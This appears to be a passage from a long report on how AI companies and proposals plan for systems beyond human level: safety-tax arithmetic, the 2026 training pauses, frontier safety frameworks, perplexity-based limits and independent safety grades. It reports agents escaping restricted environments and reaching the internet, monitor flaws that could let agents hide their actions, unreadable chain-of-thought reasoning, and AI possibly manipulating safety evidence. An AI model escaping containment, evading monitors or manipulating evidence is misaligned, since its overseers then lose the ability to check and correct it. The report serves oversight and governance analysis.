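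### The safety tax

Even an AI that people can trust has to spend effort on making its successor trustworthy. Greenblatt calls this the "deference-goodness tax", and safety tax is a simpler name. It compares the effort needed to keep a new generation safe to rely on with the effort needed to make it more capable:

safety tax = extra safety work ÷ capability work

Suppose a company plans five generations of AI, each requiring two months of capability work. With a tax of 50%, each generation needs another month of safety work, so the company needs

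5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5 extra months

and finishes after 15 months instead of ten. The delay would be shorter if separate teams could do some of the safety work at the same time, but they can't fully test a model before it exists.

A rival that starts three months later and does not slow down for alignment work would finish a generation every two months, while the careful company takes three. Both would finish the third generation nine months after the careful company starts, and the rival would finish the fourth a month earlier. To avoid falling behind during the five generations, the careful company would need a five-month lead or some way to slow the rival down.

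The timing of the tax matters as well as its total. If the tax starts at 100% and halves with each generation, the five generations take slightly less than four extra months, but three of those months come in the first two generations. The careful company then loses its three-month lead after the second generation, earlier than it would with a constant 50% tax.

Greenblatt doesn't know how high the tax will be. It could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable, or safety work could take ten times as much effort as capability work. He expects such methods to exist eventually, which would make the tax small in the long run. The tax also depends on how much AI speeds up each kind of work. If AI made the capability work in the example four times as fast and the safety work only twice as fast, each would take about two weeks, and the tax would rise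 from 50% to 100%.

A company can also do less than the full amount of safety work and accept more risk. This would be tempting if a rival were close behind, especially because nobody can measure precisely how much safety work is enough. Greenblatt warns that the AI systems may also be unable to determine how much their successors need.

His estimate of perhaps more than 90% for a handover that starts well allows for a lead of only about a month. In the example above, one month would cover a tax of only 10%. But his scenario is one of very fast software progress, and if each generation took 12 days of capability work, a 50% tax over five generations would add

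5 × 12 × 0.5 = 30 days

He also expects the AIs to gain more time as they go, for instance by advocating new policies, making agreements with rivals or sabotaging foreign adversaries. Publishing good safety methods would also help, because rivals might use them.

The estimate is a guess, and Greenblatt marks it with a question mark. It also leaves out the time needed to prepare the first handover. A company with a fixed lead has to divide it between preparing the handover and the work the AIs do afterwards, and he doubts anyone will know the best split. If a month is too short, the company will probably find out only after people have stopped checking the work.

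### Whether companies will spend AI labour on safety

A company could have many AI systems capable of doing research and still assign few of them to safety, as it does with its human staff now. Its nearest rival will probably be only a few months behind, so the company will face the same pressure to put capabilities first.

Companies might change their priorities once their systems become dangerous. That would be sensible, but a promise to change later is hard to rely on because the rewards for continuing will be larger by then. A company could make its promise more believable by shifting some of its resources to alignment work now.

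A small, constant share of AI labour may also be enough, provided the problem doesn't get much harder from one generation to the next, which Leike hopes small steps will ensure. If a company always devotes 5% of its AI labour to alignment, that 5% gets much more done as the AI improves, but the time between generations also shrinks. If AI makes both alignment and capability research 20 times as fast, alignment researchers do 20 times as much work a month but have a twentieth as many months before the next model, so they get as much done per generation as before.

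Anthropic reported that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI itself was driving, the share was about 12%. The higher share is mild evidence against the prediction that companies will divide automated researchers between safety and other work in the same proportions as their other resources. But the figures cover only one week, and most of the computing power for AI-driven research still went to other work.

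The company replies that these estimates are conservative and that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. That is reasonable, since an interpretability researcher may spend a month thinking about a small model while a capability team uses thousands of chips. Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards before it announced in November that more than 100 others would follow, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Neither the computing shares nor the transfers show how much of the work addresses systems more capable than people, rather than the faults and security holes of present ones.

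OpenAI's record is the clearest reason for doubt. When it launched the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The promise did not cover computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2%. Even so, the promise was unusually specific. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, as the Slovenian magazine Monitor reported in *Pretresi v OpenAI*. OpenAI dissolved the team that year without fulfilling the promise, with more than three of the four years left.

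OpenAI continued to publish alignment research after dissolving the team. But the promise depended on OpenAI remaining willing to keep it. An outside body able to see how the company was using its chips would have given the researchers a firmer assurance.

### What the pauses of 2026 bought

Companies did delay some capability work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models.

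The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its defences and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

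OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their actions from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that take more effort. METR and Redwood Research reported separately that a pilot review earlier in the year had uncovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

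The pause was useful, and OpenAI says it came "at a real competitive cost". But the work OpenAI describes was mostly on containment, which can improve a lot in 11 days. Nobody could learn in that time why a model tries to escape, or whether its successor will. OpenAI also didn't announce until 23 October that training had resumed, so for three weeks outsiders could easily have thought that the pause was still in force.

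Anthropic's delay was longer. In November the company postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it might wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company planned to improve its security, its training environments and its models' alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can help develop more advanced ones, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

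The 14-day wait may matter more than the six weeks. If a generation takes two months, the wait lengthens it by about a quarter. If AI reduces a generation to 12 days, the wait more than doubles it. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which is also when the company would gain most from shortening the wait. The wait also gives people some time to look at a model before it starts shaping the next one.

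### Proposals to slow the whole industry

The pauses were short partly because companies made them alone. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down together. His essay takes up the theme of *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by AI company employees, and links to it. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable.

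He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. He now considers models a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong, and thinks that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument than a general appeal to caution because it includes a use for the extra time. The existing delays are small by comparison, adding up to weeks.

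Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the plan and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too.

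Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but he said research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not address the problem Amodei started with, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could block its training, internal use or commercial release.

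On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, even if the system is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared thresholds eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

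OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. The measure is convenient because companies can calculate it exactly once they agree on which text to use. But reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so OpenAI would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations.

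OpenAI wants the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model. Astra's reasoning reveals much less than its predecessor's, so this would be a demanding test if OpenAI applied it to its own models. The company has not given a level of perplexity or monitorability at which development would stop.

MIRI goes much further and wants governments to agree on an international halt to the race to superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no AI could solve alignment without already being too dangerous to build, an extra year or two of automated research will not be enough. A halt would not depend on researchers finishing by a particular date, but it would have to cover every country able to train such systems and might have to last for decades. Greenblatt says he might be happy with a pause of several decades in which people do the alignment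 research, but he thinks it would probably be harder to achieve than a successful handover.

In June, Anthropic also proposed a way to temporarily suspend frontier development worldwide, on the condition that no competitor used the suspension to get ahead. Daily Sabah reports that this condition was widely considered nearly impossible to meet in the near future.

### The case against slowing

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the good that AI could do. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, many people would die because of a year's delay. But people would also lose the benefits if they lost control of the technology, so the harm from a delay must be weighed against how much it reduces that risk.

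Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is less than the extra year or two he proposes. To gain that much time without falling behind, the United States would need China to slow down too, or would need export controls to hold it back. Amodei supports both, along with stronger protection against model theft. But he says an agreement to slow down would be hard to verify, so democratic countries acting alone could probably gain months rather than years.

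Greenblatt objects that it might sometimes be safer to build a more capable system before anyone is confident that it is aligned, if that system could then slow down more reckless developers. This is possible in principle, but every company that considers itself the responsible one could use the same argument, and all of them would then go faster.

Others reject the warnings or question the motives behind them. Bloomberg's Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules, and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. David Sacks, Trump's former top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to sideline its competitors. The researcher Gary Marcus said in June that the companies' talk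 of a slowdown sounded like marketing ahead of their stock market listings.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slower pace. A common limit on the pace of development could indeed protect whichever company is ahead, which is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to set it. The same conflict of interest affects a company that says it is safe to go faster.

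## What company frameworks and plans say about systems beyond human level

Companies publish safety frameworks, which link levels of AI capability to required safeguards and set out when the company will go ahead or hold back. Companies write these policies themselves and can revise them. California law now gives the policies some force by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice.

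Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons show how a framework works. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make and use a weapon that might cause a catastrophe. Staff test whether a model can do this. If it can, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model. Executives then decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead.

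This procedure is workable for weapons, because experts know roughly what dangerous help looks like and the company can block requests for it. A system more capable than people may itself be the source of danger, and it may do harm inside the company before release. Nobody has a list of safeguards known to work in that case. The thresholds closest to superintelligence concern AI that automates AI research and AI that could undermine the people overseeing it.

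### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

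Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last updated in July as of early November, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

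In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic employee Karnofsky (2026) points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily have read the old version as a binding promise. Both points are fair, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause when its rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to skip a pause and a promise would matter most.

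Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has built or is about to build such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay early if it loses its lead. And if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

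Suppose Anthropic is about to build a model that automates AI research. One rival is two months behind and has good safeguards, and another is three months behind and has poor ones. Neither of Anthropic's commitments would apply, because one requires a clear lead and the other lapses if even one competitor has poor safeguards. This is probably the most dangerous of the three situations.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise is broader than any in the policy, but he makes it in a parenthesis and gives no test for when the company would stop.

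### When AI doubles the pace of AI progress

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

Doubling has a precise meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples, and better algorithms make each unit of it go three times as far. Effective computing power then grows by a factor of

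3 × 3 = 9

At double the rate of progress, two such years fit into one, so it grows by a factor of

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

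In July Anthropic considered a case in which new ideas become so hard to find that progress would fall to half its usual rate, but AI doubles it again, so the pace stays normal while half of it depends on AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling each other out. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But people's ability to oversee the research depends on how much of it they still do and understand themselves, and that could fall a great deal while the overall pace stayed the same.

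In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of the risk report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not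 crossed the threshold by then.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, it said it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Both findings can be right, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded from METR's work that the company was past the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic.

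The measurements are too imprecise to settle the matter. METR later estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the example above, where growth is ninefold in a normal year, that range means between 17-fold and 729-fold growth a year. At Anthropic, the company itself decides how to interpret such numbers.

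Relying on expectations is sensible, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Zinner notes that the missing material included forecasts for future models.

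### What Anthropic has to do now

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's published constitution. It also plans ambitious security projects. Its planned alignment assessments will use interpretability and test whether its own auditing methods can be fooled. It will publish what it finds.

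Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is more demanding: a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic adds that AI might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the developer should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. Such manipulation is the main danger of the delegation strategy. Anthropic clearly recognises it, but the remedy is among the recommendations it says it can't promise to follow alone.

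The November finding could also trigger the promise to delay, since Anthropic now expects to build models that cross the threshold. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such models. That evidence seems unlikely, because OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic addressed delegation more plainly in an earlier version of the prospectus. It did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company was considering a policy change to keep people in control of that process. A firm rule requiring this would limit delegation more directly than anything in the July text.

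### Who checks the decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must describe the evidence about the company's models, estimate the risks that remain after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development goes ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses the same risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is a separate body that chooses some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company.

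Anthropic brings in outside reviewers if a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust has to approve them. They see a nearly complete report and publish their criticism.

Review of Anthropic's risk reports is a real check on the company's reasoning, but it comes late. After executives approve a report, Anthropic sends it to the board. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of that and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews completed before the board considers a report, and may later require this. It also has 30 days to publish an analysis once it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. If AI cut the time between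 model generations to 12 days, Anthropic could train two more generations before that analysis was due.

Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that the company calls public targets rather than hard commitments. Some are easy to check. For example, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outsiders. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with what outsiders had found between April and September.

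The jailbreak goal worked well because two groups were looking for the same thing and Anthropic could compare their results. Anthropic has no similar benchmark for deciding whether a model is aligned. Its plan for "systematic alignment assessments" lists methods but not the result a model must achieve. Once a year, an outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, though it won't judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

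### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each type of risk. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

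For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if AI makes it possible to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to sustain that pace for several months. In OpenAI's example, a new generation takes about four weeks.

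The speed measure would trigger very late. A company producing a generation every four weeks would have built about three in the first three months, before anyone could say the pace had lasted. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling, and Anthropic can act on a forecast. OpenAI might notice sooner by recognising a superhuman research scientist, but its framework has no criterion for that, as the critical post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out. According to the same post, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, hacking and sandbagging, but none assessed its capacity for self-improvement.

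OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough. This is the clearest instruction to stop in any of the three companies' frameworks, but OpenAI writes the specification itself and so decides when the halt ends.

A threshold of this kind has already had some effect. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Later that month, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this finding and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI delayed some training and released Astra in September.

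OpenAI's experience with hacking safeguards may not carry over to self-improvement. The company can reduce the danger of a skilled hacking model by limiting which customers can use it for hacking. But OpenAI's own researchers would be the ones using a model that improves AI, so a similar safeguard would have to restrict the work the company most wants done.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has left itself room to lower its standards because of what another company does. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 changes to its framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. Among other conditions, the framework requires OpenAI to say publicly that it is making such an adjustment and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

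The 2025 revision also added research categories, including a model's ability to hide what it can do, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent people from shutting it down, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). An automated researcher with those abilities would be very hard to oversee. But OpenAI created these categories for risks it was not yet ready to manage with High and Critical levels, so they don't trigger the same fixed requirements.

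### Google DeepMind and reasoning that nobody can read

Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before the model can become generally available (Google DeepMind, February 2025). The company later extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research (Google DeepMind, September 2025). This matters for automated alignment research, which could go wrong even if no customer ever uses the model.

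Google DeepMind has also tried to write a threshold for misalignment. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) addresses instrumental reasoning, which means working out how to get something that serves a further goal. For example, a model might reason that if it behaves well during tests, people will give it more access. The company wants to detect when a model becomes good enough at this to undermine human control if nobody takes extra precautions.

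As a precaution, Google DeepMind proposes an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought for signs of deception. The company expects that future models may reason effectively without leaving a chain of thought that anyone can verify. According to *DeepMind AI safety report explores the perils of “misaligned” AI*, a press account of version 3.0 of the company's framework, it might then be impossible to completely rule out that a model was working against its operators. Google DeepMind said it was researching solutions but did not have a good one.

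The admission is useful because it identifies where the method stops working. A developer could decide in advance not to build models past that point, but Google DeepMind did not do so in version 3.0. It called its misalignment levels exploratory and illustrative, and set no explicit criteria for how much risk it would accept. Astra's reasoning has since proved harder to read than its predecessor's, so the problem no longer looks remote.

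Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The new version treats misalignment and AI research as a single area of risk, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary. Combining them is reasonable, since a misaligned model would have its best opportunity for sabotage while helping to build its successor. The summary adds that the company still relies on its own judgement and has little accountability to outsiders.

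### Google DeepMind's technical plan

Google DeepMind's framework covers decisions about particular models. The company's method for supervising systems that know more than their overseers is in a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, who call it a roadmap rather than a solution.

Their central idea is amplified oversight, which aims to let people judge an AI's output as well as they would if they understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it. Other AI systems would help by explaining those reasons and, as in debate, pointing out flaws.

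Developers can't supervise every situation this way, so Shah and colleagues want the good behaviour rewarded in training to carry over to situations that no one checked. Monitors would watch for cases where it doesn't.

Google DeepMind has begun to test the supervision step with a debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which used mathematics problems with known solutions. The plan also has to work for judgements such as whether a new model is scheming, which Shah and colleagues leave to future research. Their paper is a research agenda, so it has no rule for what the company should do if debate doesn't work well enough by the time it is needed.

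### The three frameworks compared

The table uses the July 2026 text for Anthropic and the April 2025 text for OpenAI. The entries for Google DeepMind combine its 2025 announcements with version 3.0.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest relevant threshold | AI could replace the research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or cuts a generation to a fifth of its 2024 length | AI could destabilise the world by speeding up AI research, or could undermine human control |
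| Evidence needed to go ahead | A risk report that weighs risks against benefits | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development | A safety case, with no stated limit on acceptable misalignment risk |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and the Trust | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
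| What triggers a stop | No strong safety argument while clearly ahead, or weaker precautions than uniformly careful rivals | Reaching Critical before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Rejection of the safety case, which blocks general release |
| Left to future work | Which tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, and which safeguards are enough | What counts as an adequate safeguard at Critical | How to oversee a model whose reasoning nobody can monitor |

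Anthropic says that it can't yet specify the tests or safeguards in detail, and asks for "a strong argument" instead. This has an advantage over a fixed list, which could become obsolete within months. But Bowkis and colleagues' work suggests that an argument can look strong even when every study behind it shares the same mistake. Who judges the argument therefore matters as much as the standard it has to meet, and all three companies make the final decision internally.

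Other developers have written less about systems beyond human level. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. xAI's August 2025 framework did cover loss of control. One of its conditions for release was a lying rate below 50% on a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs.

The French company Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu and 14 other companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Each promised to set its own thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a fuller framework that covers loss of control, as a non-binding proposal to Chinese developers.

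### A common limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's 30 November proposal for capability thresholds would in effect require a safety case to continue development, not only to release a product. OpenAI says it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Shared thresholds would address that. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

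Perplexity comes from the probabilities a model gives to the words that actually appear in a text. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/128 for the whole text. The perplexity is

128^(1/4) ≈ 3.4

so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between three or four equally likely words.

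The measure suits a threshold because perplexity usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. A company can train a few small models, plot their scores and predict fairly well how a much larger one will score, so it could know before an expensive training run whether the model was likely to cross the threshold. Most tests of dangerous abilities don't allow such predictions, because a skill may appear quite suddenly.

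Companies would have to agree on how to count. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If another model divided the same text into eight tokens and gave the whole text the same probability, its perplexity would be

128^(1/8) ≈ 1.8

although it predicted the text no better. Measuring prediction per character avoids this. The companies would also need a text that none of the models had seen in training, because a model that has memorised a text predicts it almost perfectly. Someone would have to keep that text secret and replace it regularly.

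A more serious problem is that OpenAI wants to limit AI relative to people, and perplexity is a poor measure of how models compare with people. Language models surpassed humans at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at most jobs. No perplexity score corresponds to human level, so the score can't show how far beyond that level a model is. Perplexity also doesn't account for how long a model reasons before answering, how many copies work together, or what tools they have. About 1,200 agents took part in the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and a perplexity score would be the same for one agent as for all of them.

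OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time to help establish a common measure. If it set a firm monitorability requirement at the first threshold, development would have to stop when people can no longer follow what a model is thinking, a problem for which Google DeepMind has no solution. But OpenAI leaves the level open. It says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't propose who would decide on society's behalf.

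### Amodei's checkpoints and waiting periods

Amodei's proposed law, like OpenAI's scheme, links permission to capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to a cap on computing power. An expert public agency would set capability thresholds, and could block the training or deployment of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds either. He thinks compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

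Under Amodei's proposal, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment that the company may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants companies to stop altogether and regards 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI needs six more generations to reach the level he fears. Anthropic's wait would then add up to

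6 × 14 = 84 days

or 12 weeks. The wait that Amodei wants the law to impose would add up to between 360 and 540 days, roughly the low end of the extra year or two that he has said alignment research needs. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because capability researchers could carry on with the previous model during the wait.

The exemption for safety research may be more valuable than the delay itself. During the delay, only alignment researchers would have access to the company's most capable AI, reversing the usual priorities. This would help only if the company could separate alignment work from other AI research. Leike observed in 2022 that most daily work in alignment looks like any other AI research, and a team that used the new model to make training more reliable could describe the result as either.

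## How independent reviewers and company insiders judge the plans

Amodei and OpenAI both want companies to be allowed to build more capable AI only if safety has kept up, so someone would have to judge whether it has. Outside experts already try to do this in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out about twice a year. The institute is a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the summer edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June.

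The companies did worst on existential safety, the area that covers AI systems able to match or exceed people. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

### What the reviewers looked for

The institute uses four indicators for existential safety: the company's strategy, its monitoring of models in internal use, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. A good strategy would include a technical agenda "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems", a way to detect misaligned systems and stop them escaping, and clear criteria for halting development. The institute also wanted to know how a company would prevent insiders from using a superintelligence to seize power.

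A company needed quantitative safeguards to earn an A. The institute looked for a numerical limit on the chance that control or alignment would fail, and found none at any of the nine companies. This standard is very demanding, since nobody knows how to calculate such a number for a system more capable than people. But a C required only a basic strategy with limited safeguards, and no company's average was as high as a C.

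In its evidence to the reviewers, the institute wrote that it had found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring that human-level AI stays aligned or under control. For Anthropic, it instead listed a 2023 essay on what to do if alignment turns out to be easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible, and Amodei's aim of having interpretability tools by 2027 that reliably detect most problems in a model. For OpenAI, it listed a page of safety principles and an AI system that monitors everything the company's standard internal coding agents write and do. For Google DeepMind, it listed the technical roadmap by Shah and colleagues.

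The table shows each company's grades and how many papers the institute counted on preventing extreme risks, from 2023 to May 2026.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ | 28 |
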